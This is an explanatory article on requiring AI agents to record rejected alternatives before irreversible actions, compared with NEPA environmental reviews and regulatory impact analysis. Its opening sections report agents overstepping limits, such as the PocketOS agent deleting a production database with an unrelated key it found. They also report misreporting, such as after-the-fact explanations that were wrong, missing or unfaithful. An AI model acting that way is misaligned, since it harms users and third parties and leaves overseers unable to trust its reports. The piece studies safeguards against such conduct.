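# Requiring AI agents to document rejected alternatives before consequential actions

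## What would an agent have to write down, and why ask for it?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by using software tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Some researchers and engineers propose that before an action that is hard or impossible to undo, an agent should write an alternatives record, which states the options it considered, the one it chose and why it rejected the others. The idea resembles an older practice in public administration, where agencies compare alternatives in an environmental impact statement before they approve a large project. For software agents, the proposal is new and few studies test it as a whole. As a result, much of the argument for it starts from accidents.

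### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to handle reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database (the live one its customers depended on) with a single call to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted it. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

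Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the agent was on a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software where developers can try changes safely. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a key to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, wrote that he had created this key only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also be used to delete production data. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to erase the backups on the same volume too.

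The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway turned out to keep separate off-site backups and had restored the data by Sunday.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, reproduces the logged request, which consists of a web address, the key, the instruction to delete a volume and the volume's identifier. Railway's system treated it like any other authenticated request from a script. The request is about as good a record of what happened as one could wish for, but it contains nothing about the credential mismatch, the agent's belief that it was working in staging, or any other fix the agent might have considered.

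Crane's post shows the same command, followed directly by the agent's answer when he later asked why it had run it. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether other environments shared the volume, and should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. Those two alternatives are the first to appear in the story, and the agent wrote them down only after the database was gone.

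A month later, a developer, garysmith1234 (2026), used the case in *Deliberate* to pitch a logging tool, arguing that Crane could see the call that deleted his data but not that the agent had other options and picked the worst. The pitch slightly overstates the evidence. Other options certainly existed, but nothing that Crane or Railway published shows that the agent weighed any of them, and an agent that never considered stopping to ask has no rejected option to log. In a case like this one, a rule that requires a record of alternatives may therefore have to make the agent consider them as well.

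PocketOS was one of several such incidents. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes two earlier ones: in July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a declared freeze on changes, and in February 2026 an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted one along with its automated snapshots. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers 199 agent incidents, 67 of them involving coding agents, and places 27 in a class of high-impact actions for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. These collected incidents show that the type recurs, but they give no rate, since nobody counts the deletions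 that went fine.

### How an agent acts, and when an action is consequential

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier AI tools, which produce an output on request and leave a person to decide what to do with it. An agent takes the actions itself, over many steps and with limited oversight.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, an environment, and the user or institution that delegates the task. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its tool calls. In the PocketOS case, the model was Claude Opus 4.6, the harness was Cursor, the environment included the company's files and Railway's servers, and PocketOS delegated the task.

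The model generates reasoning and a tool call. The harness runs the call and returns the result as more text. The model then generates the next step from all the text so far, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it. Zhu and Cai trace this pattern to ReAct, an early design that interleaved reasoning with actions and observations. At PocketOS, the text would have included an error about credentials and then the contents of a file containing a key, and each step made the next one look like progress.

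A model on its own only produces text, so a separate program, the harness, has to carry out any action the model proposes, such as a deletion. The harness could therefore hold back certain calls until the model has written a record of the alternatives it rejected and a reviewer (a person or a second AI model) has read it.

A consequential action is one whose harm would be large or hard to reverse, such as deleting data, paying money, or sending a message to outsiders. Reversibility is harder to judge than the size of the harm, because it often depends on the surrounding system and can't be determined from the command alone. In April 2026, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once, though Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. Kaya and colleagues found a similar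 difference between systems when they gave small open-weight models hazardous tasks across nine database systems. On Apache Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, none of 432 trials ended in permanent loss of protected rows. On SQLite, 15% did, although in more than half of the loss trials across all systems the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of one table.

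Zhu and Cai distinguish the third parties an action affects from the people who delegate it, because the third parties may never have agreed to anything. The drivers at the rental counters had not hired an agent, and most had presumably never heard of PocketOS. Sending a message or cancelling a booking also affects people who may not have agreed to it, even when little data changes hands.

Any rule that lets the agent decide which actions are consequential has a problem here. If the agent's later answer is right, it thought the volume was a staging volume, so it would have considered the action minor and skipped the record.

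### Four kinds of text that are easy to confuse

An action log lists an agent's calls and their results. The harness or the service writes it, so it does not depend on the model's honesty or memory. However, the log may not show what a call actually did. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses an agent that purged a user's emails without her consent. If the agent had used a general command line, the paper's proposed monitoring could have flagged an unapproved command, but not the emails that the command deleted.

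A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model generates while working towards an answer or action. It has the advantage of coming before the action, and it may well mention alternatives, but it doesn't have to. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that when a choice appears in a trace, somebody has to identify the alternatives and the criterion before anyone can judge the choice independently. Crane's post contains no trace from before the deletion, so readers can't tell from it whether the agent considered asking first.

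Crane got an explanation afterwards. It was fluent and specific, and the press called it a confession. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* objected that a chatbot cannot confess and that nobody should expect it to apportion fault accurately. Live Science added that models generate text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, which here included a user demanding to know why his data was gone. Only parts of such an answer can be checked. Crane compared the safety rules the agent listed with the rules in his own project and found them consistent, but he had nothing against which to check its statement that it had "guessed".

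Such explanations can also be factually wrong. After the Replit deletion, the agent told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback then restored the data. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, agents left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials in which they caused damage, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting. Of the reports they wrote, at least 4% missed or denied the change. These figures come from small models and measure whether an agent correctly reported what it did, which is easier than explaining why it did it.

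An alternatives record differs from all of these in its timing and its form. The agent writes it before acting, as a separate statement with a fixed job. An invented one for the PocketOS case might run:

> I plan to delete the storage volume. I could (a) stop and ask for the correct credential, (b) look up which environments use the volume, or (c) delete it now. I chose (c). I rejected (a) because the task is routine and the volume belongs to staging, and (b) as unnecessary for the same reason. Any sign that production uses this volume would change my choice.

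Option (a) is the no-action option, which means not acting or stopping to ask, and the other options are compared against it. The last sentence is a reversal condition, the fact that would have led to a different choice. Unlike the real log, the invented record states the assumption that the whole decision depended on, so one lookup could refute it. Such a record might still fail, because "The volume belongs to staging" reads like a fact, and a reviewer who did not already doubt it might well let it pass.

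### What the record is supposed to do

The most direct reason to ask for rejected alternatives is that writing them down may help the agent choose better. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) borrow from cognitive science the term "epistemic action", which is something a person does to improve the basis for a choice before making it, such as placing alternatives side by side. They argue that designers of agents neglect this step, and that sometimes the comparison needed to judge the evidence does not yet exist. In the PocketOS case, the idea would be that a model that has to write "look up which environments use the volume" as an option is more likely to do it. That seems plausible, since whatever the model writes becomes part of the input to its next step. But the paper makes a general argument about design and does not test whether requiring a list of rejected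 options prevents bad actions.

A second claimed benefit is that a record helps the reviewer. Someone asked to approve a bare deletion command has little to go on, and people who see many approval prompts tend to start approving them without much scrutiny. A record lets the reviewer object that the agent dismissed an option too quickly or relied on an assumption they know to be false. This helps only if the reviewer can stop the action. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rates PocketOS at zero for control, because the instructions forbade touching production but nothing technical prevented it. A record of alternatives that no one has to approve wouldn't prevent the action either. After the incident, Crane demanded confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, narrower keys, separate backups and published recovery commitments, but not a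 record of reasons. Railway's delay on deletions would have spared him the weekend's disruption even if the agent had recorded nothing.

The remaining benefit is evidence after a failure. Leung and colleagues distinguish reconstructing an event (what happened) from reconstructing a state (which instructions were active, what the system had retrieved, and which tools, keys and approvals were in play). They focus on insurance claims, where an outsider must be able to establish the cause of a loss without relying on the insured company's memory or narrative. An alternatives record would add a dated statement of what the agent took to be true and what it claimed to be weighing. Crane had to ask for that afterwards, and the asking influenced the answer. Leung and colleagues also warn that investigators can reconstruct a tampered memory file perfectly and still be misled by it. Similarly, a well-preserved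 alternatives record proves what the agent wrote, but not whether any of it was true.

### Two doubts

The records might turn into boilerplate that an agent reuses in every case, so that readers learn nothing about the particular action. An agent that must list three options before every deletion can always list three, but it may include some only to reject them. It can also justify never asking the user by writing that "asking the user would cause delay", a reason that fits nearly any task. The PocketOS agent gives some ground for this worry. It could recite the rule against destructive commands after breaking it, so being able to state the rule evidently did not ensure that it acted cautiously.

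The other doubt concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what drove the model's choice. Suppose an agent writes that it deleted a volume without asking because the user was offline. If it would have done the same with the user online, the stated reason is unfaithful, even though the user really was offline.

A record can be unfaithful to the agent's actual reasoning even when every detail in it is accurate, and a reviewer who checks the facts will not notice. A record can also be faithful but mistaken, as the invented PocketOS record would be if the agent really did act on the belief that the volume belonged to staging.

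How much the second doubt matters depends on the purpose of the record. Listing options is useful if it prompts the agent to check something, even if the reasons it gives played no part in its decision, and a reviewer can catch a false assumption without knowing whether it influenced the model. But an investigator who wants to learn why the agent acted needs the stated reasons to be the real ones. For that purpose, an unfaithful record may be worse than none, because it can lead people to fix the wrong thing.

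## How do environmental and regulatory reviews require alternatives to be considered?

Since 1970, US officials have had to write something close to an alternatives record under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which covers projects that the federal government carries out, funds or permits. Before an agency approves a project that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish an environmental impact statement that describes the likely effects and compares the proposal with other ways of meeting the same need. These rules could inform the design of a similar requirement for software agents, but they aren't evidence that it would work, because agencies are human institutions that take months or years over a decision.

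### From the trigger to the decision

A dispute over a ski resort in Washington State illustrates most of the steps, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) recounts it in detail. In 1978, Methow Recreation asked the U.S. Forest Service for a permit to build the resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest.

An agency first decides how much review an action needs. It must write a full impact statement if the action has a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" on the environment. If the action has no such effect, or the agency can't tell, it writes a shorter environmental assessment, which leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to a full statement. Agencies also keep lists of categorical exclusions, which are types of action that normally do no significant harm and need neither document. *Judicial Review and the National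 Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (Hart, 2022) cites official estimates that exclusions cover 95% of the actions subject to NEPA, assessments about 4% and full statements 1%. An official who wants to skip both documents must therefore fit the action into a category the agency set in advance, a constraint that an AI agent doesn't face if it judges each action for itself.

The agency then states the purpose of the action and the need for it. At Sandy Butte, the Forest Service wanted to evaluate the potential for skiing and to decide whether to permit it on all or part of about 3,900 acres. That wording leaves little room for alternatives unrelated to skiing, such as a campground.

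The statute calls for "a reasonable range" of alternatives, each of which must be technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose and need. The Forest Service compared five levels of development, from none to 16 lifts with room for 10,500 skiers at a time.

The lowest level was the no-action option. The study predicted that even without a resort, private building in the valley would add cars and wood stoves, and air quality would fall below state standards in certain winter weather. Since 2023 the statute has expressly required agencies to analyse the negative environmental effects of not going ahead. An agency therefore has to forecast the effects of no action, as it does for the other options, and that forecast can also be wrong.

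Agencies usually think of more options than they study in depth. Until recently, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, required them to discuss briefly why they had eliminated the rest. This is the part of the procedure most similar to an AI agent's record of why it rejected alternatives. It is also one of the less secure parts, because the requirement came from the regulations, and the statute does not mention eliminated options.

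The agency sets out the effects of the remaining options side by side. The Sandy Butte study covered water, soil, wildlife, air, vegetation and scenery for each level of development, along with traffic, population, energy use and the market for skiing. It showed, for example, that air pollution from wood smoke rose with each larger level of development.

Outsiders can comment at two points. When an agency announces that it will prepare a statement, it must ask the public for comments on alternatives and effects, so a neighbour can propose an option before anyone has drafted the comparison. Under the Council's regulations, the agency also circulated a draft and had to answer responsible opposing views in the final version. The agency circulated the Sandy Butte draft in 1982, and the final study included criticism from the state's Department of Game, a local citizens' council and Friends of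 the Earth.

Finally, the agency chooses an option and explains why in a record of decision. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a new runway at Lambert airport in St. Louis, its record included a 125-page account of how it made that choice, according to the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The FAA had rejected a new airport elsewhere and a high-speed rail line because neither met the project's purpose, then compared two runway plans and the no-action option in detail.

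### How a narrow purpose removes the alternatives

In the late 1980s, Burlington Air Express, a cargo airline based in Fort Wayne, Indiana, considered seventeen sites in four states for a new hub and picked Toledo Express Airport in Ohio. The airport was half a mile from a park with one of the world's twelve oak savanna communities. Toledo's port authority expected the hub to bring a thousand jobs and nearly $68 million a year, but some nearby residents sued.

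The FAA's impact statement listed five alternatives: approve the plan, approve a different layout at the same airport, route the planes differently, approve another airport (including Fort Wayne), or do nothing. The agency studied only the first and last in depth. Writing for the appeals court in Washington, D.C., Judge Clarence Thomas upheld that choice in *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991).

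Thomas reasoned that "[t]he goals of an action delimit the universe of the action's reasonable alternatives." The FAA had written vaguely of its duty to review airport design, but Thomas took its goal to be launching a cargo hub in Toledo to help the city's economy. A hub in Fort Wayne could not meet that goal, no matter how few people its planes would disturb. The FAA dropped the other layouts and flight routes, and the other airports in Toledo, because of technical problems and cost.

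Thomas illustrated the need for this rule with a utility that wants to build a nuclear reactor in Vernon, Vermont. Without some limit on alternatives, the agency would have to discuss a reactor in Texas and hydropower from Quebec, and its statement would turn into boilerplate. A reactor in northern New York is a fair alternative if the purpose is to supply New England with energy, but a much weaker one if the purpose includes jobs in Vernon. Thomas also said that an agency may not define its objective so narrowly that only one option could meet it, because the statement would then be a formality.

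The dissenting judge thought this had just happened. The FAA had taken Burlington's word that Toledo was its only viable site, although the company's consultants had recommended Toledo only as a business judgement and the company conceded that it would have preferred to stay in Fort Wayne. He also found the no-action option slanted, because the FAA had counted the jobs Toledo would forgo if the FAA refused permission but not the jobs Fort Wayne might keep.

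The majority's view on this point has lasted. The Eighth Circuit later relied on *Burlington* for the rule that an alternative is unreasonable if it does not fulfil the project's purpose, and the 2023 amendments added a similar condition to the statute. An AI agent could narrow its purpose in the same way by writing a single line. If the PocketOS agent had given its purpose as "remove the faulty staging volume", deletion would have been the only option that qualified. If it had given "get the staging task working", asking for the right credential would also have qualified.

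### A duty to look before deciding

The Forest Service decided to issue a permit at Sandy Butte, and four organisations challenged the decision. The appeals court sided with them, holding that NEPA required the agency to reduce the harm, to produce a full plan for doing so, and to analyse the worst case where it lacked information about the effect on mule deer.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that NEPA prescribes a process for making informed decisions and leaves the result, even an unwise one, to the agency. The Forest Service had to discuss in reasonable detail how to reduce the harm, but it did not have to adopt any of those measures. It could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire mule deer herd would be lost, as long as it had properly identified and evaluated that loss.

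The Court gave two reasons for requiring a process that still permits a bad decision. An agency that has to examine the consequences of a decision is less likely to discover them after it has committed its resources. Publication also gives the information to people who can act on it, such as the county officials who controlled wood stoves and building in the valley. The Court thought such procedures were almost certain to affect what agencies decide, but this was a judgement about institutions, and it cited no measurements.

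Courts enforced the duty by asking whether the agency had taken a "hard look" at the environmental consequences. NEPA has no provision for lawsuits, so challengers sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an "arbitrary or capricious" decision. Hart explains that plaintiffs often argue that an agency chose too low a level of review, gathered too little data or failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives. The judge is supposed to check whether the agency considered these things and explained its decision, not whether the judge would have made the same one. In practice, some courts examined agencies' decisions much more closely than others.

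An agency that failed hard-look review could lose its approval. *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (Hite, 2025) describes vacatur, in which the court cancels the decision, as the ordinary remedy, though a court may instead send the matter back to the agency and leave the decision standing in the meantime. The risk of losing an approval gave agencies a strong reason to take the document seriously, and perhaps also to make it very long.

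### The law in late 2026

Congress, the president and the Supreme Court have since loosened these requirements or shortened the process. The 2023 amendments limit an impact statement to 150 pages, or 300 for an action of extraordinary complexity, and an environmental assessment to 75, not counting citations and appendices. An agency has two years to complete a full statement and one year to complete an assessment. It can extend these deadlines, but a project's sponsor can ask a court to set a schedule if the agency misses them. The sponsor may also draft the statement under the agency's supervision, but the agency must evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for its contents.

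The Council on Environmental Quality has withdrawn the regulations that had governed the details of NEPA reviews since 1978. An appeals court had declared in a case about the FAA that the Council had no statutory authority to issue binding rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Council on Environmental Quality Rescinds NEPA Regulations*. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that the regulations were based on. The Council withdrew them the next month and completed the process with its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It received about 108,000 comments on the withdrawal, of which some 90,000 were form letters and about 457 were unique, and none changed its conclusion. In June 2026 it also withdrew 18 guidance memos, the oldest from 1976, according to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP).

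Agencies now follow the statute and their own procedures. In September 2025, the Council offered them a template along with non-binding guidance, according to Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that most agencies' new procedures reflect the template and reduce the opportunities for public comment. Accounts of NEPA from before 2025 can therefore be out of date on the details, but the statute still requires agencies to compare a reasonable range of alternatives, including no action.

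The Supreme Court has limited how closely judges may check environmental reviews. The federal board that licenses new railways had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after six public meetings, more than 1,900 comments and an environmental impact statement of over 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining that the line might encourage. Justice Kavanaugh (2025) wrote the majority opinion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which reversed the appeals court. He held that the board had to study the effects of the railway, but not those of separate projects it did not regulate.

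Under his opinion, the agency also judges which alternatives exist and whether they are feasible, and courts should defer to any choice within "a broad zone of reasonableness". A short explanation can be detailed enough. A deficient statement need not undo the approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project if the statement had included more. By that test, a missing alternative matters only if including it could have changed the decision, which is close to what an agent would have to declare in a reversal condition.

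The Congressional Research Service concludes that the *Seven County* ruling and the new regulations together let each agency decide more of a review's scope. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 13 court cases published after the ruling and puts the agencies' success rate in them at 92%. Thirteen cases are too few to show how much the ruling changed agencies' chances of winning. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* also counts eighteen NEPA cases in the Supreme Court, all of which the environmental plaintiffs lost.

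### The same idea for regulations

Governments ask agencies to make a similar comparison when they write rules. In the United States, Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, tells agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of the available alternatives, including not regulating. For a rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, the agency must assess reasonably feasible alternatives and explain why its planned rule is preferable to them, which in effect creates a record of rejected alternatives.

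The explanation goes to the White House budget office's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which can return a draft rule for more work. The order creates no right to sue, so this review happens within the government, before the rule takes effect.

Circular A-4 provides guidance on how to do the analysis. The Biden administration revised it in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text. Under that text, the analyst starts from a baseline, which is the best estimate of how the world would look without the rule. The analyst should then generally compare at least three options: the preferred one, a stricter one and a less strict one. This gives some protection against straw options, because the stricter and less strict options have to be real points on the same scale as the preferred one, but less protection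 against overlooking a different kind of solution.

The European Commission assesses major proposals in much the same order. Under its 2021 guidelines, officials define the problem and the objectives, describe what would happen with no change of policy, screen a broad set of options and compare those that remain. They then submit the draft assessment to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, whose members come from inside and outside the Commission. The Board judges the quality of the analysis and leaves policy decisions to the politicians. If it gives a negative opinion, officials must revise and resubmit the assessment. A proposal normally needs a positive opinion to go forward, although the Commission's political leadership can let one through after two negative opinions.

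### Reasons that come too late, and reasons made up

Any duty to give reasons invites two kinds of cheating, and US courts have a doctrine for each.

A court may judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency itself gave, so it cannot uphold the decision for a better reason that someone supplies afterwards. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *SEC v. Chenery*, a dispute between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the managers of a utility holding company, who had bought its shares during a reorganisation. The SEC refused to let them profit from the purchases, citing principles from earlier court decisions. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the refusal, and it declined to uphold the order on any other ground. The SEC reconsidered, reached the same result on the basis of its own expertise, and won in 1947. Thomas applied the same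 rule in *Burlington* when he reviewed the FAA's choice of goals on the grounds that the FAA had advanced.

The doctrine requires an agency to give its reason when it makes a decision, so its lawyers can't improve on that reason later in court. By that standard, the explanation that Crane later drew out of his agent would not count. An agency can still reach the same conclusion for a new reason, as the second round of *Chenery* shows, but it has to make the decision again. The doctrine doesn't establish that the original reason was sincere.

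A reason given at the time of a decision can also be false. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the evidence before Ross was enough to support such a decision, but it rejected his explanation, by five votes to four, because it appeared to be contrived. Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and his staff had looked for a department that would request it. The Court sent the matter back, and the government dropped the question.

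This case raises the faithfulness problem in a legal setting, where the doubt is whether an official's stated reasons are the real ones. Ross's memo could pass an ordinary check of its reasoning, and only internal documents and testimony about how the decision was made revealed the problem. Courts seldom examine such evidence because they first require a strong showing of bad faith, and they do not reject a stated reason merely because an official also had unstated ones.

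### What could carry over to agents

Much of this procedure would be easy to copy. A company could list in advance the kinds of action that need a record, as agencies list the kinds they exclude from review. It could take the purpose from the user's instructions so that the agent cannot narrow it, and require the agent to state what would happen if it did nothing. Timing is easier to enforce than in government because the harness controls when a tool call runs. A dated copy of the record would almost automatically settle the *Chenery* problem of reasons supplied after the fact.

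The courts' role is harder to replace, because judicial review works partly by arriving while there is still something to protect. The Utah railway won approval in December 2021, and construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. Crane's database was deleted in nine seconds, and no later ruling could have undone that. The useful models for agents are reviewers who act beforehand, such as the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. Even those reviewers have weeks to read a draft, and a person would also need time to judge the alternatives an agent can write in a moment.

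Another difference is that environmental reviews consult the public, whereas an agent's record would usually go to one reviewer, who may know less about the system than the agent does. At Sandy Butte, the state's wildlife agency and the residents knew things about the valley that the Forest Service might have missed, and they had their own reasons to speak up. The drivers waiting for their rental cars would not have heard about the deletion in advance under any version of the rule.

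The lawsuit over the census question could draw on emails and witnesses to show that the stated reason was contrived, whereas an agent leaves only text that it generated itself. However, an investigator can often run an agent again with one fact changed to see whether it still makes the same choice. Nobody could replay 2017 without the Department of Justice's request to see whether Ross would still have wanted the question.

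## Did those reviews improve decisions or produce boilerplate?

A court can read the document to see whether an agency compared alternatives, but it is much harder to tell whether the comparison changed the decision, because nobody can see what the same officials would have approved without it. So some researchers have measured how much text agencies copy from one statement to the next, and others have checked whether projects changed between the first proposal and the final approval. All of them studied human agencies, and mostly the few large projects that get a full impact statement, so their results apply to AI agents only by analogy.

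### How much of the text is copied

Standard text is useful in a document of several hundred pages. Ulibarri, Marantz and Scott (2019), in *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents*, point out that it frees staff for other work but makes a document harder for the public to follow. They add that courts have repeatedly condemned it in impact statements.

In *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents* (2022), the same researchers, Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri, measured boilerplate in 1,015 impact statements that 22 federal agencies published between 2013 and 2020. They used local document alignment, which looks for closely matching passages in documents that otherwise differ. Comparing whole documents could miss such passages, because two long statements can share a ten-page section and still look different overall. They then used statistical models to see how reuse varied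 with the agency, the statements' authors, the type of project, its location and the involvement of consulting firms.

Most reuse occurred where standard wording had a clear substantive reason, or where statements shared authors or consultants. (Two projects in the habitat of the same protected bird, for instance, might need the same paragraph about its nesting season.) Scott and colleagues conclude that agencies are largely not treating the reviews as a formality. That seems fair where the wording had a substantive reason. Reuse by shared authors or consultants is more ambiguous, since a consultant who pastes in an old section may be passing on what the firm has learned or may just be saving time.

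The sample is also limited to full statements. It leaves out the shorter environmental assessments, which are far more common and where the temptation to reuse text is presumably greater. According to the notes with the data, *Plain-text conversions of U.S. Final Environmental Impact Statements from 2013-2020* (2021), the sample also excludes cases in which one agency adopted another's statement, and keeps only one document where two agencies filed almost identical ones for the same project. Those exclusions are sensible, since such copies would have inflated the results.

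A bigger problem is that measuring copied text doesn't reliably identify straw options, the alternatives that an author lists only to reject them. An agency can write a detailed, site-specific account of an alternative it never meant to choose, and the alignment method would count every word as original. A copied paragraph on why burying a power line costs too much, meanwhile, may be correct each time. To identify a straw option, a researcher would need to know whether the agency would have picked it under any circumstances, which can't be determined from the text alone.

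It is easier to test whether the wording changes when the facts do. In *Recycled text and risk communication in natural gas pipeline environmental impact assessments*, Hileman, Angst and colleagues (2021) tested this on the assessments for 46 large pipelines that the federal energy regulator approved between 1997 and 2019. For each pipeline, they recorded how many miles crossed ground with a high landslide risk and extracted the sentences about landslides from the section on geological hazards. Two assessments had no such sentences. They compared every pair of the other 44, 946 pairs in all, and scored each from 0 to 1 for how similar the wording was and again for how similar the risk was. They then subtracted the risk score from the wording score, so a result near 1 meant nearly the same text for very different risks.

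Assessments of pipelines on more dangerous ground tended to include more sentences about landslides, but the wording did not correspond closely to the risk. Many assessments used the same phrases and changed only the place names and figures.

One of the 46 was the Leach XPress pipeline, which crossed high-risk ground for 118 of its 134 miles. A landslide caused a section in West Virginia to rupture and explode within six months of the pipeline's opening in 2018. Nothing in the study suggests that better prose would have prevented this, and anyone could have read the mileage. Hileman and colleagues argue only that readers without technical training can't tell whether a number in a standard sentence is alarming. A specific, accurate text can therefore fail to warn them.

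### Did the projects change?

The Council on Environmental Quality reviewed NEPA after 25 years. According to *Making the Connection* (Boling, 2010), the review found that the duties to consider alternatives and involve the public made it easier to discourage poor proposals and supported innovation, but that agencies had no effective way to confirm that their analyses were right or that promised protections worked. The criticism is perhaps stronger evidence than the praise, because the Council administers NEPA and Boling was its lawyer.

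More direct evidence comes from oil and gas fields in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, compared the projects as first proposed with the agencies' final decisions and found that the approved versions did substantially less environmental damage. Most of the reduction came between the draft and final statements, when agencies receive and answer public comments. Reductions were also larger when the statement considered a broader range of alternatives.

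That last result is encouraging and is the closest this literature comes to testing whether listing alternatives helps, but it is only a correlation. Projects with more room for improvement may attract both more alternatives and deeper cuts. Companies that expect a long review might also ask for more than they need, in which case some of the reduction is bargaining. Other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, also encouraged cuts, although Ruple and Capone judged that outside factors could not adequately explain the whole change.

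Ruple and Capone then studied land-use plans in *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction* (2016). They examined sixteen plans that the Bureau of Land Management revised in the same four states, and compared the no-action option (continuing current management) with the plan the Bureau approved. On average, the area open to cross-country driving fell from about 616,000 acres to 206,000, and the area open to drilling and mining on standard terms fell by a quarter. The predicted numbers of wells and jobs did not change significantly. But the area with a special conservation designation also shrank, by 18%, though this change was not statistically significant. The study was small, tested fourteen measures without correcting for the number of tests, and was partly funded by an environmental group. Ruple and Capone call the results preliminary.

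In this second study, all but about 2,000 of the 410,000 acres that closed to cross-country driving were already marked for closure in the draft, before outsiders could comment. Writing the draft may have changed officials' minds, or they may have intended to restrict driving from the start of the revision, in which case the document recorded the decision without influencing it. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

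A study of 27 water and energy projects in California is less encouraging. In *How Does Stakeholder Involvement Affect Environmental Impact Assessment?*, Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019) trained software to sort the sentences of each statement by topic, such as water, air, habitat or climate, and compared the draft with the final version. The median document grew from 475 pages to 520, but the balance of topics did not change substantively. They see this as reason to doubt that public comments bring new information to light or change the course of a project.

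Their measure is coarse, though. An agency could move a power line to spare a wetland without changing the share of sentences about habitat. So these results contradict the oil and gas study less directly than they first seem to. Ulibarri and colleagues also mention a 2013 finding by Hansen and colleagues that the impact statement itself had little effect on regulators' final decisions, but that the working group formed to prepare it did have an influence.

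Gerrard (2009), an environmental lawyer with long experience of these documents, takes a similar view in *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom*. He believes that impact statements most affect the people who write them, since few senior officials read past the executive summary. He describes two ways this happens. In the near miss effect, the project team learns early that a site would need, say, a difficult wetlands permit, and redesigns the project to avoid it. In the tourniquet effect, the team finds the one or two harms that would trigger a full impact statement and removes them, so that a short assessment will do.

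The second of these is apparently very common. Mandelker (2010), in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, reports a claim that agencies take this route ninety percent of the time. It probably does reduce harm, but the studies above would miss that reduction because it happens before there is a draft to compare with the final decision. However, the agency avoids the full comparison of alternatives by promising to limit the damage, and the 25-year review found that often nobody checks whether it kept the promise.

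### The critics' case

Critics of NEPA say that agencies decide first and write the analysis afterwards, that the documents are too long for anyone to use, and that the process holds up projects the country needs.

Dearden (2015) argues in *A Foreordained Formality* that an agency can follow each required step, offer false alternatives and go ahead with its preferred plan if it knows how courts will review its work. His example is a project to thin trees in Oregon's Pringle Falls Experimental Forest, one of the forests the Forest Service sets aside for research. The project's impact statement survived a challenge in a federal appeals court. Dearden thinks impact statements for experimental forests have become impossible to review, partly because these forests are unusual and partly because the rules reward agencies for being disingenuous.

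Court records can't show how widespread boilerplate is. *A review of recent NEPA alternatives analysis case law* (2006) counted 37 appeals over alternatives between 1996 and 2005, and agencies won 30 of them. The most common complaint was that the agency had left out a reasonable option, followed by the complaint that it had defined the project's purpose improperly. The high win rate could mean that most analyses were sound, or that agencies had learned what judges accept.

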